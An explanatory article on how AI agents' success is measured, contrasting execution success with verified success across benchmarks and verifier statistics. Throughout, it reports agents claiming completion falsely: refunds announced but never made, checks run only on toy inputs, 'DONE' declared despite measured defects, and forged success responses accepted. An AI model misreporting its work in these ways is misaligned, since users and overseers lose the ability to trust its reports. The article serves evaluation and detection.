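# Execution success and verified success: how AI agents' work is checked by code, LLM verifiers and people

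## What it means for an agent to succeed

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's booking system. People who build or buy agents want to know how often the agents succeed, but "success" can refer to two different measurements. Execution success means that an attempt ended without a fatal error and produced an output of the expected kind, whether or not that output is correct. Verified success means that a check outside the agent found that the result meets the task's requirements. Execution success takes almost no effort to record, since most software already logs crashes. Verified success requires someone to decide what a correct result looks like and arrange for code, an LLM or a person to check for it.

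### One cancellation, four statements

Suppose a customer asks an airline's customer-service agent to cancel a reservation and refund their card. The agent can look up bookings, consult the airline's policy, cancel reservations, issue refunds and send messages. A run, or trajectory, is the full sequence of actions, tool results and messages in one attempt at the task. The end state is what the run leaves behind, in this case the reservation and payment records. If the agent closes with "Your booking is cancelled and the refund is on its way", that message is its completion claim. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also distinguishes the end state from the claim, using a flight booking as its example. The agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

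An observer could make four separate statements about such a run:

1. The run ended without a fatal error.
2. It produced an output of the expected kind, in this case a closing reply to the customer.
3. The agent says that the task is done.
4. The result is correct: the reservation no longer stands, the right sum went to the right card, and nothing else changed.

Execution success is the first two together. Neither of them implies the third or the fourth, and the third does not imply the fourth. The cancellation could succeed on any combination of the four and fail on the rest.

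| | The run finishes with an output | The run breaks off with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Claim made, result correct | The agent cancels, refunds and tells the customer | The agent does all this, then the session crashes during a last, needless lookup |
| Claim made, result wrong | The agent announces a refund that never reached the payment record | The agent announces the refund first, and the payment call then crashes |
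| No claim, result correct | Both changes go through, but the agent misreads a late warning and apologises for failing | The connection drops after both changes and before the closing message |
| No claim, result wrong | The agent says it cannot help and transfers the customer | The booking system times out before anything changes |

The most important case in practice is a run that finishes and claims success but has the wrong result. Advani (2026) calls this false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, and gives the example of an airline agent that reports a $686 refund when the database has no record of it. An agent that admits it could not do the job, or hands the customer to a human, has also failed, but Advani counts this separately as honest failure because the customer knows to try again.

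An agent can also complete its task and be recorded as failing. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026) had agents install code-checking tools and run them on real projects. One agent ran such a tool on the file-transfer program curl and correctly reported its three warnings. An outdated status message then led the agent to treat its working environment as broken. It never recognised the valid result, and the run was recorded as a failure.

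### A verdict needs a specification and a verifier

Nobody directly observes whether the fourth statement is true. Someone has to write a specification of what counts as correct, and a verifier, which may be code, a language model or a person, has to compare the run with it. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier as a function that takes a goal and a run and returns a score, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure. The paper measures a verifier's quality by how well it agrees with human judgement. Verified success is therefore evidence, strong or weak, that a result is correct. It can be wrong because the verifier made a mistake or because the specification was wrong.

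A much-used specification for the airline example comes from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which agents serve customers whom a second language model plays. They multiply two conditions, each worth 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome the task's writers fixed beforehand. The second is 1 if the agent's replies contain all the information the customer needed. A run that cancels the right booking but never mentions a required refund amount scores 0.

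Yao and colleagues warn that a score of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success. An agent could break the airline's policy by changing a booking without first asking the customer to confirm, and the database would look the same as if it had asked. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) still uses this scoring rule for its own airline task. A language model also judges policy compliance in that task, but its judgement carries zero weight in the final score.

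How much hangs on this choice became clear when Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tightened the specification. They kept the original τ-bench condition and added six more, among them that the agent obey the policy, describe it truthfully and do what it says it has done. A language model judged the additions. On the retail tasks, the success rate of the model Mistral-Large-3 fell from 68% to 16%, and that of Kimi-K2-Thinking from 61% to 27%, so the two models changed places. The judge was not inventing violations on any large scale: when Cao and colleagues read all 131 of the airline successes that it had disqualified, they confirmed 124. Which ranking is the right one depends on whether the airline or shop cares how its agents reach the correct end state. (It probably does.)

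Specifications can also be too narrow. Anthropic describes a run in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a better solution for a customer through a loophole in an airline's policy, but failed the test as written. Cao and colleagues describe a case in which a customer wants to cancel a cheap ticket because of a family emergency. The policy does not allow this, so the correct end state is an unchanged database. The agent correctly refused and offered a new booking instead, which the policy permits. The program playing the customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could make the booking. The database stayed unchanged, so the run scored 1. With one more turn, the agent would have made the permitted booking and scored 0.

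Changing the verifier can halve the measured success rate for the same set of runs. Rosset and colleagues examined 594 runs by Fara-7B, a small model that operates web browsers, on the WebVoyager set of web tasks. The benchmark's own verifier passed 74.6% of the runs, while the one they built passed 37.9%. Part of the gap may come from their stricter definition of success, which counts unrequested purchases, for example, as failures. Their verifier agreed better with human labels on two other sets of runs, which supports the lower figure. However, it also rejected about three in ten of the results that people had accepted in those sets, so 37.9% is more likely too low than too high.

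### Verdict against truth

Measuring how good a verifier is requires runs whose true status is known, at least as well as careful human labelling can establish it. In a set of 100 runs, for example, 60 might be correct. A "positive" is a run that the verifier judges successful.

| | Result correct | Result wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier passes the run | 54 true positives | 8 false positives | 62 |
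| Verifier rejects the run | 6 false negatives | 32 true negatives | 38 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong results that the verifier passes (8 of 40, or 20%), and the *specificity* is the share of wrong results that it rejects (80%). The *false negative rate* is the share of correct results that the verifier rejects (6 of 60, or 10%), and the *sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of correct results that it passes (90%). *Precision* is the share of passed runs that are correct (54 of 62, or 87%). In this table, about 13% of the passed runs are wrong (8 of 62), though readers often take a false positive rate of 20% to mean that a fifth of them are.

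Precision depends on how hard the tasks are. If the same verifier, with the same two error rates, checks 100 runs of which only 10 are correct, it passes 9 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 wrong ones. Only a third of its passes are correct, and it reports a success rate of 27% when the true rate is 10%, though anyone who knows both error rates can calculate the true rate from the reported one. Precision also applies to an agent's own claims of completion. If an agent claims completion in 80 runs and 56 of those results are correct, its *claim precision* is 70%.

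*Cohen's kappa* condenses the whole table into one number by asking how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. In the first table the verifier and the truth agree on 54 + 32 runs, or 86%. But a verifier that passed 62% of runs at random would also agree with the truth quite often: on a pass in 0.62 × 0.60 = 37.2% of cases and on a rejection in 0.38 × 0.40 = 15.2%, together 52.4%. Kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the most there could be:

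κ = (0.86 − 0.524) / (1 − 0.524) ≈ 0.71

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. On the harder set of tasks, the same verifier gets only about 0.40 with the same error rates, so kappas are hard to compare between task sets with very different success rates. Human annotators also fall short of 1, with a kappa between 0.53 and 0.57 when Rosset and colleagues had at least two of them judge each of 106 web runs. Their verifier reached 0.58 against the combined human labels, which is about the highest agreement that can be measured against such labels.

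Some verifiers return a score instead of a yes or no. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well such a score separates two classes before anyone chooses a cut-off. It is the chance that a random case of one class scores higher than a random case of the other. Suppose three correct runs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong runs score 0.6 and 0.3. The correct run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong run, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Even with a good AUROC, a user can't know how many wrong results will be accepted, because that depends on the cut-off.

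Studies of failure detection reverse the meaning of "positive", so that it means "judged to have failed". Advani trains detectors for which a false success is the positive class and a true success the negative one. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which tests a tool for finding broken rules in agents' runs, likewise reports an AUROC of 0.68 for picking out failed runs. Under this convention, the two error rates in the first table swap names, so the same verifier has a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%. Its precision becomes the share of flagged runs that actually failed, which is 32 of 38, or 84%. Kappa stays the same, and so does AUROC if the score is reversed along with the classes.

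### The same words for different rates

The names of success rates vary at least as much, so a reader has to check the definitions before comparing any two rates. *PortAgent* (2025), on an agent that writes programs for dispatching vehicles in ports, reports a "code executability rate", the share of scripts that run without an error, and a "solver success rate", the share whose answer matches a reference solution. These correspond roughly to execution success and verified success. *AM-Bench* (2026) separates "Completion" from "Success", which requires a completed run to also comply with the task's requirements. In *From Bug Reports to Browser-Executable Procedures* (2026), on an agent that reproduces faults in websites, the "task completion rate" is the share of steps in the agent's plan that the run's status record marks as done, not the share of tasks completed.

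Bouzenia and colleagues call a task "self-validated" if the agent stops and claims completion, and "manually verified" if the result also passes their own inspection. A correct result that the agent fails to claim therefore counts under neither label. For the agents they borrowed, "self-validated" means only that the agent claimed completion, while for the agent they designed, it also includes approval by a built-in language-model judge.

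Shao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoOntologyBench*, report "task success" and "valid task success". An outside verifier checks both, so plain "task success" is already a verified rate. "Valid" adds only that no forbidden change took effect along the way. The headline figure in Cho's *It's Not the Capability* (2026) is a "verified task success rate". Cho distinguishes it from the ordinary task success rate for settings in which the verifier itself may crash, so that the model isn't blamed for the crash. The verifier never crashed in these experiments, so the two rates are identical. A reader who mistook them for claimed and checked success would conclude that the agents never overstate their results. The "Verified" in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, refers to the tasks themselves. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the set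 was meant to deal with tasks in the original that were impossible to solve.

Differences in denominators cause as much confusion as differences in names. Advani found 616 false successes among 9,876 customer-service runs. The paper reports this as 36% of the failed runs, which is 6% of all runs. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) gives a "silent-error rate" of 65% for one of its set-ups. That rate covers only the programs that ran to the end, and 46 of those 71 returned a wrong number.

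## What a finished execution shows and what it misses

Execution success can rest on any of several signals: a program's exit code, the absence of an exception, an error-free reply from an API (the interface through which one program calls another), a file in the expected place, or an output that another program can read. Software can check all of these easily because the checks don't require the right answer to the task, but for the same reason these signals alone can't show that the agent's answer is right.

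### What each signal establishes

An exit code is a number that a program returns to the operating system when it ends. Zero conventionally means that nothing went wrong, but whoever writes the program decides what counts as going wrong, and in an agent's run that is often the agent itself. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents build other agents, which are then tested on held-back inputs. A nonzero exit code in these tests could result from a mistake in the code, a failed self-check, an unusable response from the underlying model or the failure of an outside tool. Nearly half of the executions that failed at this stage crashed within one second, typically because they could not read their input or tried to install software in a read-only folder. The others ran for much longer and most often stopped because the new agent's own check rejected its output. An agent that stops for this reason counts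 as an execution failure, even though it would have counted as a success if it had skipped the check and handed over the same bad output.

An exception is an error that interrupts a running program. A program that runs without one has carried out every instruction it reached on the input it received, but that input can be trivial. *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) counts a generated program as working if it runs on a dummy input, and calls the resulting rate "pass@1". *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (2026) uses the same term for the share of tasks that an agent solves at the first attempt, which is a much stricter measure.

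Running a program on realistic inputs doesn't show that it is correct either, because a simulator can solve the wrong equations as smoothly as the right ones. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) examines 220 simulation programs from each of three models. Between 41% and 60% of the programs that ran contained at least one confirmed departure from the requested physics, most often a wrong coefficient or boundary condition. Among those that ran to completion, the share was 39% to 56%. Newer models did not reliably do better in a second test with a slightly different set-up. The share was 68% for GPT-6 Sol and 30% for GPT-6.1 Terra.

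An API reply without an error shows that the service accepted the request, but the request may have named the wrong customer or folder. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that some tools also return a plausible success message when they fail. A file in the right place shows only that something wrote it. In *OSWorld-Science* (2026), agents operated scientific software. In at least four of the 91 failed runs with the flow simulator OpenFOAM, the agent delivered result matrices from a substitute for the simulation.

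How much a parser or solver catches depends on the language of the output. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) covers models that translate problems into formal languages and sorts their failures into "non-runnable wrong" and "runnable wrong". An execution check would have caught about 61% of the failures on constraint problems, such as scheduling under fixed rules, because those outputs were non-runnable. It would have caught none of the two main models' failures on planning problems, because all of those outputs parsed and evaluated cleanly.

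### Why the signals are still worth recording

A success rate alone does not show whether an agent's failures are crashes or wrong answers, which need different repairs. *Beyond Executable Models* (2026) tests models of physical systems in three stages: whether the software accepts the model, whether the simulation runs, and whether the simulated behaviour meets the engineering requirements. On 38 hard tasks, using the same language model, the coding agent Claude Code produced 21 models that ran but behaved wrongly, while Pufibara, the agent the paper introduces, produced four. An execution check would have passed all of these models and so missed much of the difference between the agents.

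Crashes also leave an error message, which an agent can use to try again. In one set-up tested in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, 20 of 90 runs triggered a repair guided by the error. All 20 repaired programs ran, but only 14 gave exactly the right figure, so six visible failures became silent ones. In another set-up, the agent discarded the failed program and wrote a new one without seeing what had gone wrong. This produced the right figure in 10 of 15 runs, nearly the same rate as repair guided by the error. This second set-up had the lowest share of silent errors, yet 18 of the 87 programs that ran still returned a wrong answer.

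### AnalysisBench: what remained after inspection

The gaps are much larger in AnalysisBench, the benchmark in which Bouzenia and colleagues had agents install code-checking tools and run them on real projects. It has 35 tool-project pairs: four tools for C and C++ are each paired with five projects, and three tools for Java with five others. One task is to run AFL++ on the network scanner masscan. AFL++ searches for crashes by feeding a program many generated inputs. The agent starts from an empty container (an isolated software environment) and has at most five hours, $2 and 120 steps.

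Three of the four agents came from earlier work. RAG-Agent looks up instructions on the web and writes complete scripts in advance. Mini-SWE-Agent, a general coding agent, alternates between reasoning and running commands. ExecutionAgent specialises in getting software projects to build and run. The team built the fourth, AnalysisAgent, which works through fixed stages and can finish only after a language-model judge approves its evidence. Each agent ran with four inexpensive models.

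The team built a working set-up for every pair by hand and kept its logs and outputs as a reference. To validate an agent's result, they reran its set-up and compared what it produced with the reference. They looked for the expected files, references to the project's own code, and signs that the tool had done real work, such as warnings or explored program paths. In borderline cases they could run the same set-up for longer, without giving the agent another chance to fix it. They discussed suspicious results, such as empty reports. One person did most of the validation, and the team did not measure how often a second person would have agreed. However, most of the checks concern files and logs that outsiders can inspect.

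Each cell below gives the self-validated rate first and the manually verified rate second, in percent.

| Agent | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini-3-Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Agent | 73 / 9 | 98 / 6 | 49 / 3 | 93 / 23 | 78 / 10 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 100 / 9 | 100 / 20 | 100 / 57 | 87 / 63 | 97 / 37 |
| ExecutionAgent | 30 / 40 | 63 / 54 | 50 / 57 | 86 / 77 | 57 / 57 |
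| AnalysisAgent | 77 / 54 | 97 / 75 | 94 / 91 | 97 / 94 | 91 / 79 |

For the three borrowed agents, the first number combines execution success with a claim of completion. With DeepSeek-V3.2, Mini-SWE-Agent finished every run and claimed to have completed every task, and 57% of the results passed verification. With GPT-5-nano, it again claimed to have completed every task, but only three of 35 results (9%) passed.

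The self-validated rate in each cell is an average over three runs of each task, but the team manually verified only one of those runs. This matters most for ExecutionAgent on GPT-5-nano, where the verified rate (40%) is higher than the self-validated rate (30%). That would be impossible within a single run, because the team counts a success as verified only if it was also self-validated. But the self-validated rate had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across the three runs, so the inspected run may have been one of the better ones.

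The result for ExecutionAgent on DeepSeek-V3.2 is harder to explain, because its verified rate of 57% is higher than its average self-validated rate of 50%. The standard deviation of the self-validated rate is only 3 points, so the agent cannot have claimed 57% of the tasks in any of the three runs. Either the validators credited some results that the agent had not claimed, or one of the figures is wrong. Neither possibility would much change the gaps of 40 to 90 points elsewhere in the table.

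Bouzenia and colleagues describe three superficial signals on which the borrowed agents sometimes stopped:

- **Tool present.** The agent asks the newly installed tool for its version number or help page, gets an answer and declares success.
- **Toy input.** The tool runs, but on a small example file instead of the project.
- **Partial pipeline.** The project builds, but the agent skips the analysis or configures it wrongly, so there are no results.

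In each case the command succeeded, but the task was about a different command. Testing on a toy example is still a good intermediate step, and AnalysisAgent is instructed to do so before it moves on to the project.

To test the contribution of AnalysisAgent's internal judge, the team removed it and reran the 35 tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2. Verified success fell from 89% to 69% (31 tasks to 24). The self-validated rate also fell, from 97% to 77%, so the gap between the two stayed at eight points. In these runs, the judge helped mainly by making the agent keep working, and the agent's claims of success were about as reliable without it. The drop in claims is odd, because the judge was no longer there to reject them. Each version was run only once, so some of the difference may be chance. Giving the agent raw tool output instead of condensed logs did more harm than removing the judge, reducing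 verified success to 51%.

### EmailBench: accepted calls and unfinished work

*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) measured execution at the level of single API calls. It tested eight model configurations once on each of 206 office tasks in a simulated mailbox with a calendar, contacts and to-do lists. Depending on the configuration, between 92.1% and 99.7% of the calls went through without an observed failure, but between 20.9% and 33.5% of the tasks were passed.

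Even the first of these rates required some interpretation. Singh and colleagues count a call as failed if the reply contains an error, if a batch operation returns a list of items it could not process, or if an operation meant to change something returns "false" or nothing. An earlier analysis treated an empty list of failed items as a failure, and so counted every batch move by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as failed.

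Failed calls explain almost none of the failed scenarios. Sonnet 4.5, which had the highest pass rate, made 1,170 calls, and four failed. It failed 137 scenarios, so at least 133 of those failures had another cause. It made no call in seven of the failed scenarios. GPT-5 failed 71 scenarios without making a call, and these failures don't lower its 92.1% call success rate because the rate includes only calls the agent made.

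One of Sonnet's failures shows that a run can pass a series of checks and still leave the work unfinished. The user asked Sonnet to create three folders and move messages from automated senders to the first, then high-importance messages to the second, then all remaining unread messages to the third, without touching sent mail. Sonnet created the folders, searched the mailbox and moved several automated and high-importance messages. It then went back to listing messages, created the same three folders again and kept listing messages until it reached the 15-round limit. In its last message, it said it would continue fetching the inbox.

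Six checks in code tested the result. Three looked for the folders, two required at least four moves from each of the first two groups of messages, and one confirmed that no sent mail had moved. All six passed, but the checks on moves did not test whether messages had landed in the right folder. A language model then judged the whole workflow against a written rubric and gave it 0, because the agent had neither finished the sorting nor reported the counts. The code and rubric scores averaged 0.5, exactly the pass mark. The run failed only because the rubric was marked as critical, so a good score elsewhere could not make up for a bad one there.

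Some failures may not be the agent's fault. The simulated mailbox always listed messages as they had been at the start, so the agent could not use the list to confirm that its moves had worked. Some other scenarios required tools that the agents did not have, or concerned a different user's mailbox. With these scenarios excluded, Sonnet passed 28.3% of the remaining 152, a lower rate than on the full set. The grading also has weaknesses, including text checks that look for a search pattern as literal text, and Singh and colleagues did not compare it with human judgement. The true success rates may therefore differ from the reported ones, but grading errors would have to be very common to bring 33.5% close to 99.7%.

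### Reporting the two rates together

Benchmark designers have reported both execution and correctness for some years. *ScienceAgentBench* (2024) has agents write programs for 102 data-analysis tasks from published research. Its "valid execution rate" is the share of programs that run without errors and save their output under the correct file name. Its "success rate" also requires the output to meet a criterion specific to the task, such as a minimum accuracy for a model that predicts drug toxicity. Because a program without a valid execution scores 0 for success, the difference between the two rates is the share of tasks on which the program ran but missed the criterion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a set-up where it could run and correct its own programs, had a valid execution rate of 92.2% and a success rate of 32.4%, a difference of 59.8 percentage points. Under this scoring rule, a correct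 analysis saved under the wrong file name also counts as a failure.

*GitTaskBench* (2025) uses a similar pair of measures. Ni, Wang and colleagues gave agents 54 everyday tasks, such as restoring a photo or cleaning up a recording, each with an existing software project that could do the job. The "execution completion rate" counts tasks for which the agent produces a non-empty output file in a format the test script can process. The "task pass rate" counts those whose output also meets a quality threshold. For speech enhancement, for example, the recording has to reach minimum scores for perceived quality and signal-to-noise ratio. The best combination, the agent framework OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 72.22% of the tasks and passed 48.15%, so a third of its completed tasks fell short of the quality threshold.

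More recent benchmarks often divide results differently. *Rule2DRC* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026) tests scripts that check chip layouts against manufacturing rules. It reports a success rate and an error rate, which is the share of scripts that crash or do not compile. The remaining scripts run but give wrong answers. *GPUPhysBench* (2026) reports two measures of verified success. Its "correctness" covers programs that build, run and pass all numerical checks, while its "pass rate" also requires them to pass audits for cheating. In *MLOps-Bench* (2026), the "task completion rate" is the share of tasks for which all scoring tests pass, so despite its name it corresponds to GitTaskBench's pass rate rather than its completion rate.

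Some benchmarks still report a single combined figure. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) finds that most benchmarks for engineering simulation agents score whether the code executes, not whether the physics is right. On one of them, FoamBench, a language model's verdict on execution and a strict numerical comparison differed by about 20 points for some configurations. The paper recommends reporting execution, success on the benchmark and physical validity separately.

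### Does a higher execution rate mean a better agent?

If execution rates ranked agents in the same order as verified rates, a buyer could use the cheap metric to choose between them, even with a large gap between the two. In AnalysisBench they do not. Averaged over the four models, the self-validated rates put Mini-SWE-Agent first (97%), followed by AnalysisAgent (91%), RAG-Agent (78%) and ExecutionAgent (57%). On manually verified success, AnalysisAgent leads with 79%, and ExecutionAgent moves up from last place to second with 57%. Mini-SWE-Agent drops to 37% and RAG-Agent to 10%. Someone who chose between the three borrowed agents by the first metric would have rejected the best of them. (Why agents claim success so readily is the subject of the next section.)

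Choosing a model can go wrong in the same way. Mini-SWE-Agent had both its lowest self-validated rate (87%) and its highest verified rate (63%) with Gemini-3-Flash.

These self-validated rates include the agent's own claim, so they don't test execution alone. GitTaskBench's completion rate includes no such claim, but models can also rank differently there on completing tasks and passing them. In another agent framework, SWE-Agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed more tasks than GPT-4.1 (41.67% against 38.89%) but passed fewer (22.23% against 31.48%). In ScienceAgentBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview both had a valid execution rate of 92.2% when they could correct their own programs, but o1-preview solved 42.2% of the tasks and Claude solved 32.4%.

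The metrics partly agree. In EmailBench, the two Claude configurations had the highest call success and pass rates, and GPT-5 came last on both. When success requires a valid execution, as in ScienceAgentBench, the success rate cannot exceed the execution rate. An agent whose programs run 30% of the time can solve at most 30% of the tasks. A low execution rate is therefore enough to rule an agent out, but a high one leaves a wide range of success rates possible.

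A developer who tunes an agent to raise its execution rate may reject a real improvement. When ScienceAgentBench gave GPT-4o, running in OpenHands, experts' advice on each task, its valid execution rate fell from 78.4% to 73.5%, but its success rate rose from 19.6% to 27.5%. Execution rates fell for most agents given such advice, and the paper gives two reasons. The advice led agents to use specialised tools they knew less well, so their programs crashed more often. Without it, agents that did not know how to solve a task sometimes wrote a program that ran without error but produced an empty figure.

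## Why an agent's own report of success is weak evidence

An agent's claim that it has completed a task is easy to collect, and it is often the only account of the run that the user reads. The claim is informative only if the agent makes it more often after correct results than after wrong ones. An agent that always reports success is like a thermometer that shows 20 degrees in every room, which is sometimes right but gives no information about the temperature. Whether the claim is informative depends largely on what the agent has looked at before making it.

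### Claim precision follows the success rate

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) recorded a capable agent's claims on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate desktop software through its graphical interface. The agent ran on the model Qwen3.7-Plus and fully solved 290 of them. Partly solved tasks counted as failures.

| | Result correct | Result wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
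| Agent claims success | 267 | 64 | 331 |
| Agent makes no claim | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| Total | 290 | 71 | 361 |

The claim precision is 267 out of 331, or 80.7%. But the success rate was 80.3%, so a user who ignored the claims and assumed that every run had succeeded would have been right almost as often. The agent claimed success after 92% of its correct results and 90% of its wrong ones. None of the seven failures without a claim was an admission: six runs hit the step limit, and a content filter stopped the other. The agent could have chosen an action that declares failure, but it never did so in about 9,100 model calls. (Agents are not always this bad: most of the failed customer-service runs that Advani studied were not false successes.)

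As with any verifier, the precision of an agent's claims depends on the success rate:

precision = s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

Here s is the success rate, a is the share of correct results that the agent reports as successes, and b is the share of wrong results that it reports as successes. If a and b are equal, they cancel and the precision is s.

On the same 361 tasks, Kumar and colleagues report a claim precision of 44.9% and a success rate of 32.1% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model. The stronger agent has higher precision, but its claims are weaker evidence because it succeeds almost as often overall as when it claims success. A claim by UI-TARS raises the odds that it has succeeded from 0.47 to 0.81, a factor of 1.7, while a claim by the stronger agent raises them from 4.08 to 4.17, or about 2%. The exact figure for the stronger agent depends on how one counts 20 impossible tasks that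 an earlier stage of the system correctly refused, which are probably most of its 23 unclaimed successes. Leaving them out lowers its success rate to 79.2%, which is still very close to its precision.

### Making the agent look before it claims

*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and G, 2026) tested whether an agent's claims of success improve when it has to inspect its result first. The agents designed mechanical parts by writing programs for computer-aided design (CAD) software. The researchers wrote 13 plain-language specifications for parts such as a washer, a stepped shaft and a flange with a circle of bolt holes. The software can measure a finished shape exactly, so code could check the parts against 122 requirements on dimensions, holes, volume and similar properties, each with a published tolerance.

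Four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max) attempted every task three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 156 attempts per condition. In the single-shot condition, the model wrote its program once and could add "DONE" to the same reply, before anything had run. In the tool-use condition, software ran each program and returned the measurements, but not the target values or a verdict, and the agent could revise its work. If the agent wrote "DONE" next to new code, the software ran the code and returned the message "Your DONE was not accepted yet" with an instruction to review the measurements first. In the third condition, the same model acted in turn as planner, coder and checker, and the checker decided from the measurements whether to pass the part.

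The main outcome was the silent-failure rate:

silent-failure rate = Pr(v = 1 and d = 1 and pass = 0)

Here, v is 1 if the program produced a valid solid, d is 1 if the agent claimed completion, and pass is 1 if the part met every check. This measure is narrower than false success because it excludes claims about programs that crashed or produced no valid solid.

| | Single-shot | Tool use, measurements before the claim | Planner, coder and checker |
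|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 153 (98%) | 126 (81%) | 89 (57%) |
| Correct parts | 100 (64%) | 121 (78%) | 96 (62%) |
| Silent failures | 22 (14.1%) | 5 (3.2%) | 4 (2.6%) |
| Claim precision | 64% | 96% | 96% |

The single-shot agents claimed success almost every time, so the precision of their claims was the same as their success rate. Of their 153 claims, 98 were correct, 22 were silent failures and 33 were for programs that never produced a valid solid. An execution check would have caught those 33, leaving the 22 silent failures that make up the 14.1%.

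In the tool-use condition, the precision of the agent's success claims rose to 96%, well above the 78% success rate. All 30 attempts without a claim were wrong, so the presence or absence of a claim had become informative. The checker was nearly as precise, but it rejected 11 correct parts.

The tool-use agents received both measurements and a rule about when a claim of completion counted. To separate the two effects, Rodrigues and colleagues reran the condition with the same feedback but an older rule, which let an agent claim completion for code before seeing its measurements. Silent failures rose from 5 to 14, precision fell from 96% to 68%, and the success rate fell back to 64%. The team therefore credits the improvement to the claim rule and not to the feedback. The rule still depends on the feedback, though, because it works by making the agent wait for measurements that it could otherwise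 finish without reading.

The evidence for the rule is stronger on precision, where the change is far too large to be chance, than on silent failures. The difference between 5 and 14 silent failures could just about be chance (p = 0.056), and Qwen had two under the new rule but none under the old one. The team also ran the old rule for Sonnet and Qwen three months after the new one.

An agent can also report success after seeing a measurement that shows failure. DeepSeek-V3.2 designed a bushing, a hollow sleeve, whose bore should have run through all 30 mm of the part but stopped after 15 mm. The agent's final reply included the fact that the bore was half the required length, but still ended with "DONE" and a stated confidence of 0.60.

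The single-shot agents' stated confidence averaged 0.97 and was of little help to users. Stated confidence became a useful signal for some models once the agents had to see measurements. For Haiku, the AUROC for telling correct parts from wrong ones rose from 0.72 to 0.98. Qwen reported 1.0 confidence whether its parts were right or wrong.

Thirteen tasks are few, and two of them account for 19 of the 31 silent failures across the three conditions. An interval that allows for this clustering puts the single-shot rate anywhere between 5.8% and 24.4%. One of the two tasks, an L-shaped bracket, has a specification that permits two readings. Without it, the silent-failure rate is 11.1% in the single-shot condition and 1.4% under the measurement rule, so the contrast survives. The study included no OpenAI or Google model and used a single prompt per condition. The parts are also standard shapes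 that the models have probably met in training, so unusual parts may go wrong more often. The checks missed some errors at first: when the team tightened them, 18 of 519 verdicts changed from pass to fail and none changed the other way. (An expert's audit later found a few mistakes in the opposite direction.)

### A forged success response

Checking the result only helps if the agent checks the right thing. An agent normally sees a confirmation after submitting a form on a website, but it can be false. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, using 519 tasks on seven websites they hosted. Each agent did every task once on the normal site and once with a deliberate fault that a careful user could recover from.

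In one kind of fault, a program intercepts a change that the agent's browser sends to the server and returns the code for success (HTTP 200), but the server's data stays the same. An agent can detect this by reopening the relevant page. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an item to a shop, received the false success code and declared the run finished at its fifth step without checking the order's status. It completed the same task correctly on the normal site.

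Six agents failed 70% of 504 runs with forged responses, with failure rates from 62% to 94% depending on the model. The forged responses cannot have caused all of these failures, because the same agents also failed about 44% of the full set of tasks on the normal sites.

Across all kinds of fault, between 54% and 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed. Yin and colleagues count a run as declared finished whenever the agent uses its "finish" action, which it can do without claiming success. Four of the six agents ended nearly every run this way, so for them the figure is close to the overall failure rate. The faults lowered people's pass rate at the first attempt by 10 percentage points on a subset of 140 tasks, compared with 18 to 28 points for the agents on the full set.

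### Re-reading the state after a call

A postcondition check guards against false confirmations. A postcondition is a statement that should be true once a call has taken effect. For the airline refund, it might be that the payment record shows $686 returned to the customer's card. The check has five steps:

1. Write down the expected effect.
2. Make the call.
3. Read the state back through a separate request that changes nothing.
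4. Compare the state with the expected effect.
5. If the effect is there, report success. If it is missing, retry or report the failure. If the reading is inconclusive, wait and read again.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) builds a version of this into a wrapper, a layer of code between the agent and its tools. It mainly addresses the opposite mistake, where a call takes effect but the response gets lost. The agent sees a timeout, tries again and sends the customer a second message. Before any retry, the wrapper therefore reads the state and classifies the postcondition as true, false or unknown. "Unknown" covers systems that show a change only after a delay. The wrapper also attaches an idempotency key to each call, a label that lets the server recognise and ignore a repeated request.

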